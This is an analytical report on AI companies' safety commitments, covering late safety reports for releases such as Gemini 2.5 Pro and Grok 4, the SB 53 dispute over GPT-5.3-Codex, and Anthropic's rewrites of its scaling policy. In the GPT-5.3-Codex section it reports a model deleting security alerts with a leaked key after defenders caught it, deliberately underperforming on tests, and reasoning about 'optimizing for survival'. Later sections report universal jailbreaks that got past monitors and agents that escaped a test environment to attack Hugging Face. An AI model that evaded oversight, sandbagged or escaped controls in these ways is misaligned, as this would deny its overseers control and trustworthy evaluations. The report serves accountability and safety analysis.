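A company could have a framework without doing everything it had promised. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, but not in those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. It found conditions for halting deployment in eight, and xAI's draft was one of the four without them. A missing capability threshold does not prove a breach, because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimated risk. It is harder to reconcile a framework that has no conditions for halting deployment with paragraph IV.

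The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had failed to fulfil every part of the commitment. Its highest grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic, and it gave six companies an F. The grades reflect both whether the policies existed and how good the group thought they were.

### Five releases and their documents

| Model | Release | Safety document | Gap |
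|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | System card, 25 February | 23 days |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short model card, 16 April; detailed version, 28 April | 22 days; 34 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate system card | None planned |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card dated 20 August | At least 42 days |
| xAI Grok 4.20 | No later than 7 April 2026 | System card dated 7 April | Unknown |

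OpenAI has the best excuse for a late safety report, in the case of deep research. It first offered the tool only to Pro subscribers, with up to 100 queries a month. A day after the launch, it added a note to *Introducing deep research* (2025) disclosing that it had rated the underlying model Medium risk and would publish a system card when it widened access to Plus subscribers. It did both on 25 February. But the note left out the card's most important finding, that OpenAI's models were close to being able to help novices make biological weapons. The card also disclosed OpenAI's first Medium rating for cybersecurity.

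OpenAI planned no safety report for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it "is not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI argued that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. This argument fits the Seoul definition of frontier AI reasonably well, although OpenAI did not release those two models until two days after GPT-4.1.

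This exemption is a problem because a model can be behind the frontier and still be more capable than anything its developer has reported on in the same product line. OpenAI advertised in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* that the new models outperformed GPT-4o "across the board", so its tests of GPT-4o could not show that GPT-4.1 was below the danger thresholds. OpenAI did find that o3, a stronger model, was below High in every category. That makes a High result for GPT-4.1 unlikely, but outsiders had to infer this from a report on a different model.

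xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported eight days later. The eventual card has a "last updated" date of 20 August, so xAI may have written an earlier version. But TIME was still reporting on 29 August that xAI had released no safety report for the model. If that was correct, the gap was more than 51 days.

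xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the model's "expert-level biology capabilities" as the area of highest concern. On text questions about virology experiments, Grok 4 scored 60 percent through the developer interface and 71 percent on the web, while human experts scored 22.1 percent. xAI had added filters to block requests related to biological and chemical weapons. The card describes the versions available when xAI wrote it, so it does not establish which safeguards users encountered in July.

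The nearest case from 2026 is Grok 4.20, which xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes as already public, without giving a launch date. The model scored 54 percent on a virology test, where human experts averaged 22 percent. xAI wrote that it had released the model with "safeguards appropriate for its capability threshold", but the card does not name the threshold or report whether the model had reached it. The card's text also says, apparently by mistake, that the model did worse than people on questions about genetic cloning, while its results show 67 percent for the model and 60 percent for people.

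A report released on time can still contain little information. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and AI safety researchers also criticized it. In December 2024, OpenAI drew criticism for publishing test results from a different version of a model than the one it released.

### How the Gemini dispute developed

Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, reported that the announcement did not mention safety and called the launch "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory".

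On 2 April, Google said that it had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the wait to TechCrunch by saying that the release was "experimental". Doshi said that Google was giving people limited access so that it could collect feedback and improve the model, and that it would publish a card when it launched the production version.

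Days earlier, Google had made the experimental version available to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. It wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". In April it also added the experimental model to a research tool for paying subscribers, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in April*.

The first card, on 16 April, had only a brief section on safety tests. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the think tank Center for Democracy and Technology, called it "meager" and part of "a race to the bottom" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). A Google spokesperson said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had gone back on its commitments, and promised a fuller report "once per model family".

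The detailed version followed on 28 April. It ran to 17 pages, gave results for specific tests and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. A longer technical report appeared in late June.

A member of Parliament asked the British government whether it thought Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. The government replied on 7 July that it expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that its AI Security Institute was in talks with all major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

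On 29 August, 60 parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The campaign group PauseAI UK had organized it, and three more have since signed. The signatories included Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses Google of a "failure to honour" the commitments, citing paragraph VIII in particular. It argues that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". The signatories asked Google to:

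1. define deployment as the point when the public can use a model;
2. publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models;
3. name the government agencies and outside groups that test each model, and give the dates of their tests.

Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those from Seoul. It said its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI" (the AI Security Institute), and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other outside testers. But it told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March.

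### Did Google break the commitments?

Google's "experimental" defence is weak. The Seoul text makes no exception for experiments, and its commitments cover systems as well as models. A company could reasonably treat a trial with a few hundred selected users as part of development, but that argument is much harder to make for a free product that Google was promoting to the general public.

Even without that defence, Google may not have broken the commitments. Paragraph I required it to assess the risks before deployment, and Google says it did. If so, publishing the results late did not break that paragraph. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background document for the letter, accepts this by accusing Google of violating only the "spirit" of paragraph I. Paragraph VII requires public transparency, but a company could argue that it complied by publishing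 a framework and, a few weeks after the launch, a model card.

The Seoul commitments also did not clearly require Google to give the British institute early access. Paragraph I leaves outside evaluation to the company's judgment, and its examples of evaluators include a company's "home government", which for Google is the American one. Four major developers had agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to open their systems to testing before deployment. Computer Weekly noted in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* that three of them had reportedly not given the institute that access by late April 2024. The parliamentarians based their letter on the Seoul commitments, in which the companies promised less about early access than they had at Bletchley.

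Google's statement about the institute was nevertheless misleading. It described the checks as part of the company's "development process", which readers would naturally take to mean before release. Google could defend the wording because it was still working on the final version, but the public was using the model before the institute received it.

The critics have a better case under Paragraph VIII, which has no exception for commercial secrets. Google's first model card did not mention outside testing, and its second mentioned outside testers without naming them. When Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model, Google did not answer. It answered only 157 days after the launch, when TIME asked about the forthcoming letter.

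PauseAI calls this an explicit violation. The wording of paragraph VIII leaves some room for doubt, because a company might satisfy it with a general account of how it uses outside testers, without naming them for each model. But mentioning only "third-party external testers" hardly explains how they were involved, and the paragraph specifically mentions governments. For most of that period, Google did not do what it had promised.

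Critics of the delay itself could make a stronger case from an earlier promise than from the Seoul commitments. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies promised to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases" more powerful than the current industry frontier. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities where publishing them was responsible. "Public releases" clearly covers a free experimental version, and Google's own benchmark claims suggested that the model was powerful enough to qualify. This promise had no deadline either, but it did require a report on the model.

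### Why a late report matters near a threshold

When a developer releases a model without a report, outsiders cannot tell whether the model is below its danger thresholds or nobody has finished checking. Bankston said Google's first card might mean that the company had not finished its safety tests, or that it had finished them and decided to withhold the results until a wider release. Google said it had done the tests, but for more than a month the public had no other evidence of this.

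The difference mattered less while models were far from the thresholds, because even an untested model was unlikely to be dangerous. By 2025 that was no longer a safe assumption. Three of that year's four late documents contained warnings. Those for deep research and Grok 4 concerned biology, and the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned cybersecurity. The delays kept these findings from people who could have questioned the safeguards, though there is no evidence that the companies delayed because of the findings.

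Requiring a company to publish its conclusion before anyone can use the model also means it has to finish the tests by then. Without that deadline, staff could complete the tests later, under pressure to justify a decision the company has already made. A late report may also describe a model that has changed since the launch, as the Grok 4 card did.

The best argument for publishing a safety report after the model's release is that writing it takes time and does not itself protect users. If the tests are complete and the safeguards work, users are just as safe during three weeks without a report. A rushed report may also be a poor one, and Google's detailed version was far more useful than the short card it published twelve days earlier. This is a fair defence of a small trial such as the first release of deep research, but Google could have held back a model with hundreds of millions of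 potential users for a few weeks until the report was ready.

### What the law now requires

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told TechCrunch that companies were free to choose whether and when to publish a system card. That has since changed in some places, including California, where SB 53 now requires public reports. xAI (2025) states that its framework complies with the law.

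The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with weapons of mass destruction. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

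The code's chapter on safety and security covers much of what the parliamentarians asked of Google:

- **Timing:** a developer must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time it places the model on the market. It may take up to 15 more business days only if the office accepts that it is acting in good faith and it supplies an interim report without delay.
- **Outside testing:** the report must include any available reports from independent evaluators, or justify not having used any.
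- **Deployment:** under the Act, a company can place a model on the market even if it charges nothing for it, so a free release is not exempt merely because the company labels it experimental.

If these rules had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro from its launch, Google would have had to send the AI Office an interim report almost immediately and a full report by 15 April 2025. Google published a short model card on 16 April and the detailed version on 28 April.

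The code requires developers to tell the public much less. They send the full report to the AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office should therefore be able to tell whether a developer has tested a new model and how close it came to a threshold, but the public may still have to wait for the developer to publish its results.

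## GPT-5.3-Codex and the dispute over what OpenAI's framework required, February 2026

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model for long-running tasks and the first model it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. Within days, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by leaving out a safeguard that the company's own Preparedness Framework required for such a model. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had intended a narrower requirement. The framework's text supports The Midas Project's reading better than OpenAI's, but no authority has publicly ruled on the complaint.

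### The High rating

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it predicted that its models would cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". It classified that model and the next one, GPT-5.2-Codex, as below High.

A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out. OpenAI therefore rated the model High as a precaution, as it had done for ChatGPT agent in biology.

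OpenAI had clearer test results this time. It studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm, concluded that each had required the same three skills, and set a threshold on a test of each skill. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds.

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting advanced vulnerabilities | Professional-level hacking puzzles | About the same | About the same |
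| Working consistently | Attacks on real vulnerabilities in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Carrying out an attack from start to finish | 15 simulated network attacks | 8 passed | 12 passed |

OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex scored only three percentage points higher on the consistency test, which ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap amounts to about three more successes in 102 attempts. The new model improved more on simulated attacks, although a model passed a scenario if it succeeded in at least one of 16 trials.

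In one of those scenarios, the network's defenses caught the model and stopped it before it finished. The model then found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts, and completed the task. OpenAI had left the key there by mistake. After the company fixed the mistake, the model failed the scenario.

OpenAI considered good results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability, because real targets are messier and better defended. Irregular, an outside security lab, also tested the model on scenarios that required it to plan and carry out attacks in several stages, and it completed none of them.

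### Safeguards against misuse

OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and monitored its use with the same two-stage design it had built for ChatGPT agent. On deliberately difficult examples, the second stage caught 77.8 percent of dangerous prompts and 88.8 percent of dangerous answers, but about three-quarters of the answers it flagged were acceptable.

Any logged-in user could use the model's advanced hacking abilities by default, but those who used them frequently had to verify their identity through a new program, Trusted Access for Cyber, to keep access. OpenAI could also send risky requests to a weaker model or suspend an account. At launch, the model was available only inside Codex, OpenAI's coding product, according to the post *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

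OpenAI's red-teamers spent 1,375 hours testing and found six universal jailbreaks that got past the monitor on every test prompt. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours, which worked on about 78 percent of a set of prohibited requests when given up to 200 tries per request. OpenAI decided that these findings did not need to delay the release, partly because it could still detect and ban people who used a jailbreak.

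In March, OpenAI extended its High cybersecurity safeguards to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### The disputed sentence

The Midas Project's complaint was about a different danger, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned model that is also good at hacking might escape its restrictions or sabotage research while OpenAI's own staff are using it.

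For models rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires security controls, protection against misuse "for external deployment", and "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

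OpenAI had already written in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had intended to require these safeguards only for models that combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

The sentence covers internal use, so selling the model to customers would not by itself have triggered the requirement. But OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-5.3-Codex, and the company did not argue that they used it too little to count or that a precautionary rating carried fewer obligations. It had written that the rating activated "the associated safeguards".

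For five months, OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of Codex, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". If the requirement applied, OpenAI had almost certainly not met it, so the dispute is about how to read the framework.

### Which reading fits the text

The condition about autonomy has a basis in the framework's text. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the column that describes the risks of a High model, where OpenAI warned that a model with long-range autonomy that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring might compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. The next column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so a reader could reasonably match the misalignment safeguards to this risk and conclude that a model without the autonomy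 does not need them.

But the safeguard itself has no autonomy condition. OpenAI limited one item in the same list to external deployment and another to large-scale internal deployment, and it could have added an autonomy condition in the same way.

Another table in the framework also gives The Midas Project some support. Its entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capabilities "in any of the Tracked Categories". This requirement might apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy, but the entry doesn't include that condition. The entry on undermining safeguards, by contrast, refers to a "discovered" capability or tendency.

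That table is weaker evidence than it first appears, because its column is headed only "Potential response". A literal reading would also have called for a misalignment report in July 2025, when OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology. OpenAI had either overlooked the entry for seven months or never read it literally.

AI Lab Watch read the main list literally well before the dispute, describing cybersecurity in April 2025 as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, reached a similar view after the release, writing, "From reading the relevant docs … it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

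OpenAI's published requirement has no exception for models that lack autonomy, and people outside the company can hold it only to what it published. OpenAI's reading does fit the safeguard's purpose, and may well be what its staff intended. But the company had known since at least November that a High rating was coming, and it left its framework unchanged and published its interpretation on the day it released the model. Anthropic had at least amended its security standard before it released Claude Opus 4.

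### What OpenAI knew about the model's autonomy

Even under its own reading of the framework, OpenAI needed grounds for thinking GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks through the command line, and on the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

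Some outside evidence supported OpenAI. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found the model strong on narrow, well-defined tasks but weak at long-horizon planning and adapting to changing scenarios.

Other evidence, however, suggested that the model could work autonomously on long tasks. OpenAI itself wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model was still making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project said that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

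OpenAI's two findings are also hard to reconcile. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out enough steps "to realize a 'High' threat model (e.g., a cyberattack)" without human direction. OpenAI had just concluded that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate cyberattacks from start to finish. That ability overlaps so much with long-range autonomy that OpenAI should have been uncertain about both. They do differ, since a person might still choose the target and supervise an automated attack, and long-range autonomy includes deceiving people where necessary.

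OpenAI used a different burden of proof for hacking than for autonomy. It applied the safeguards for hacking because it could not show that the model was below the threshold, but it left them out for autonomy because it did "not yet have evidence" that the model had the ability.

Another reason OpenAI thought the risk was low was that the model showed little tendency to misbehave. The company's internal monitoring suggested this, and Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found low rates of covert deception. But the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on tests, and in some cases its reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

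Apollo also found that the model was much better than GPT-5.2-Codex at sabotaging AI research when told to do so, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1 compared with 0.66. It also beat human experts. The tasks were short and did not test whether the model could hide the sabotage under realistic monitoring. Still, Apollo warned that such gains might reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, which is the kind of argument OpenAI made about autonomy.

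### What SB 53 added

Before 2026, OpenAI's framework was a voluntary promise. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law defines such risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, requires developers to report serious safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers. The state attorney general enforces it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block.

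The state largely lets a developer choose what goes in its framework and change it when necessary, as long as the developer follows the framework and is honest about it. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. On that view, OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding a few words to the framework before the release.

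This approach also gives companies a reason to make vague commitments. A developer can break the law by omitting a safeguard it promised at a specific threshold, but a violation is much harder to prove if it promised only to use its judgment. OpenAI's sentence was specific enough to make a legal complaint possible, and the company defended itself by saying the wording should have been narrower.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident" it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public.

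### Later complaints and the California lawsuit

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the law. OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. This brought manipulation back into an OpenAI framework a year after the company had stopped tracking persuasion. The framework defines loss of control to include a model evading its developer's controls, much the same danger that the disputed safeguards addressed.

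The Midas Project accused OpenAI in September of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied, explaining that the newer document showed how its practices under the Preparedness Framework matched the regulations. That does not explain why OpenAI left out the tiers, and this time readers could see they were missing without having to interpret an ambiguous table.

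California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over a different matter. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and refused to give investigators full information about other incidents.

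The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The court may therefore decide whether OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards without deciding what the framework required in February. The July attack involved newer models, so it is not evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. But it does show that within six months OpenAI faced the danger behind the disputed sentence, that a capable model would get past its controls during internal work.

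In February, OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. It was still preparing the next version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The sentence that OpenAI had called ambiguous apparently remained unchanged for at least six months.

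## Anthropic rewrites its scaling policy, 2024 and 2026

Anthropic has substantially rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) twice. In October 2024 it demoted one of the triggers for ASL-3, its stricter safety standard, before any of its models had reached that trigger. On 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. It argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe if its competitors carried on. Critics replied that people had trusted the promise because it did not seem to depend on what competitors did.

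### The autonomy trigger, October 2024

The first policy, published in September 2023, tied ASL-3 partly to autonomous replication, a model's ability to gain resources, copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. A model would need ASL-3 protections if it succeeded on 50 percent of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours. Anthropic wanted the tasks to be easier than full replication so that they would give early warning, and it called the five it listed placeholders.

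In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint". If a model reaches it, the company runs more tests and speeds up its work on stronger safeguards, but no longer applies ASL-3 automatically. Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and no longer thought replication abilities at that level called for ASL-3. It also added a threshold for models that can do AI research.

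No model had reached the old trigger, but the tests behind that finding had weaknesses. Anthropic disclosed that some of them left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. The company had also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, and had finished one round of tests three days late. It said there was a low risk that the tests had substantially underestimated the models. But a member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team acknowledged that the tests had significantly underestimated them, while saying that the models were so far below the thresholds that better tests were unlikely to change the result.

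One critic accused Anthropic of having quietly downgraded the trigger months earlier, when its test report on Claude 3 Opus called a 50 percent score on the autonomy tasks a "yellow line", which sounded like only a warning. The same employee answered that staff used "yellow line" for the score at which they could no longer rule out a dangerous ability, and "red line" for the ability itself. By this account, crossing the yellow line triggered ASL-3, so the two documents agreed.

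Another reader compared the documents and found that the policy's 50 percent figure applied to a general class of tasks, while the yellow line applied to five specific tasks. Anthropic had therefore not misstated its policy, though it might have chosen a poor test. The critic withdrew the accusation.

A critic at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, made a broader complaint that has held up better, which was that Anthropic had replaced numbers with descriptions and was asking people to trust its judgment. Outsiders did lose a figure they could have checked. Defenders pointed out that the old numbers were less exact than they looked, since the tasks were placeholders, and that the new version was clearer about which attackers the company's security had to stop. The change freed no existing model from ASL-3, so Anthropic was probably not trying to avoid an immediate burden.

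Anthropic also widened its competitor clause in the same rewrite. According to GovAI, the first policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second policy, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The clause, which was in a footnote, later became central to the argument over whether Anthropic had broken its word.

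### What replaced the promise to pause

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not follow its own safety procedures. It repeated the idea in later versions until version 3.0, which contains no such general promise. The company now weighs a model's risks against its benefits, publishes its reasoning, and separates what it will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do.

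| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise governments on the most worrying threats | A similar argument that covers well-resourced groups, probably with SL4 security |
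| Sabotage by AI systems | Report on the models' abilities, its monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, test models' alignment and get outside review | A strong argument that covers attacks by leading states, misuse by company insiders and dangerous goals in the models, probably with SL4 security |

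Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations for all developers "unilaterally", but it does expect to meet those for known weapons and for sabotage. It kept this division in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, after rewording the threshold for new biological weapons.

The biggest change in the table concerns SL4, the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which a company could protect its model weights from theft by state-level attackers. GovAI equates SL4 with the ASL-4 security standard in Anthropic's old policy, which the company would have had to meet before going further with a sufficiently dangerous model. The new policy includes SL4 only among its recommendations for all developers.

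Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its thresholds, and cyberattacks from the list of dangers it was still assessing. GovAI found no explanation for either change in the new policy, but suggested that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

To keep pressure on its own staff, Anthropic created a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. It calls these "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its progress openly. One goal was to find jailbreaks for its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outside participants in its bounty program combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal with an automated system on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This improved its testing, though Anthropic set the goal and judged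 the result itself.

### Risk Reports

A system card covers the launch of a model. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic added Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models as a group every three to six months. They cover all its public models and any internal model that could pose significantly more risk than the public ones, including at least those that do large-scale research inside the company without human involvement.

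In each report, Anthropic describes the threats, its evidence about the models, its safeguards and the risk that remains. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic argues that the danger across the industry is high but that its own models add little to it, the company must compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation.

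Risk Reports address a gap in the older system, under which Anthropic could proceed only by arguing that its model was below the threshold or that its safeguards were good enough. The public would learn more from a Risk Report, but Anthropic could admit in it that the danger is high and still go ahead.

Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. A model counts as highly capable if it could, for example, dramatically accelerate AI research. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They receive an almost complete version of the report and can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential details. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers.

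GovAI welcomed the reports, noting that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, but objected that Anthropic would mostly be "grading its own homework". The first two reports give some reason for confidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that the company had failed to run biological classifiers on contractor platforms. It also set out the company's argument about misaligned models over dozens of pages as a series of separate claims, which makes the argument easier to attack. But outsiders learned of the classifier failure only because Anthropic found it and chose to describe it.

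### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic gave several reasons that build on one another:

1. **Tests leave an ambiguous zone.** The company had expected a model's arrival at a threshold to be a clear event that would persuade others to act. Instead, it often could not tell whether a model had crossed. It could apply safeguards to its own models as a precaution, but "we cannot rule it out" was a weak argument for asking a whole industry to do the same.
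2. **Governments have moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that, by the time models reached the higher thresholds, governments would see the danger and help. In the United States, federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead.
3. **No company can provide the strongest safeguards alone.** Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that SL5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.
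4. **A lone pause could make things worse.** If careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace. The careful ones also lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic decided not to get around the problem by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily meet them, because it considered this contrary to the spirit of the policy.

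The third reason only partly supports Anthropic's case, because RAND's statement is about SL5, while the recommendations that Anthropic declined to adopt on its own mention SL4. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and had earlier written the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments, was franker. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed attackers in time, except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. Anthropic might therefore have been able to keep its old promise, but it did not think doing so was worth the delay.

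As its fourth reason, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, described the situation as closer, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark Semafor also reported.

Another reason for the change, as GovAI summarises it, was that the old system gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a good argument for separating the assessment of risk from its consequences. It is also a reason to be careful with Anthropic's earlier findings that its models were below the higher thresholds, because the people who made them worked under that incentive.

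### What the old policy achieved

Anthropic credited the old policy with making the company build better classifiers against biological and chemical weapons, and said that ASL-3 had proved feasible at a reasonable cost. It also pointed out that other developers and lawmakers had followed its example.

The claim about classifiers is the most convincing, because Karnofsky described how the policy helped. Blocking jailbreaks required researchers to build the classifiers, engineers to run them cheaply, and other staff to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. Partner companies that sold access to Claude had to run them too. Most of these people had other priorities, and the policy gave them a common requirement. Karnofsky was less sure that this had been the best use of so much effort.

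The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how quickly data could leave its systems, but people inside the company disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. One reading was achievable but not very ambitious, and Karnofsky thought a more ambitious one was out of reach. He concluded that targets work best when they are hard but possible, and the Roadmap is based on that idea.

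### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics objected first to the timing. The pause commitment had barely constrained Anthropic while its models were far from the higher thresholds, but by early 2026 its leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross them within two years. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had also written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, said that the companies always go back on expensive safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due".

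Karnofsky replied that the change had been under way since February 2025 and was not a response to any dangerous model. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, similarly said that staff had discussed something like it since January 2025. These accounts make a last-minute retreat unlikely, but they do not answer the main complaint, since Anthropic itself said that it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels. The company foresaw that the promise would be hard to keep and dropped it early.

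In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its commitments, which is more honest than changing the rules just before a release. But he argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, and that it should lose some trust even if dropping them was right.

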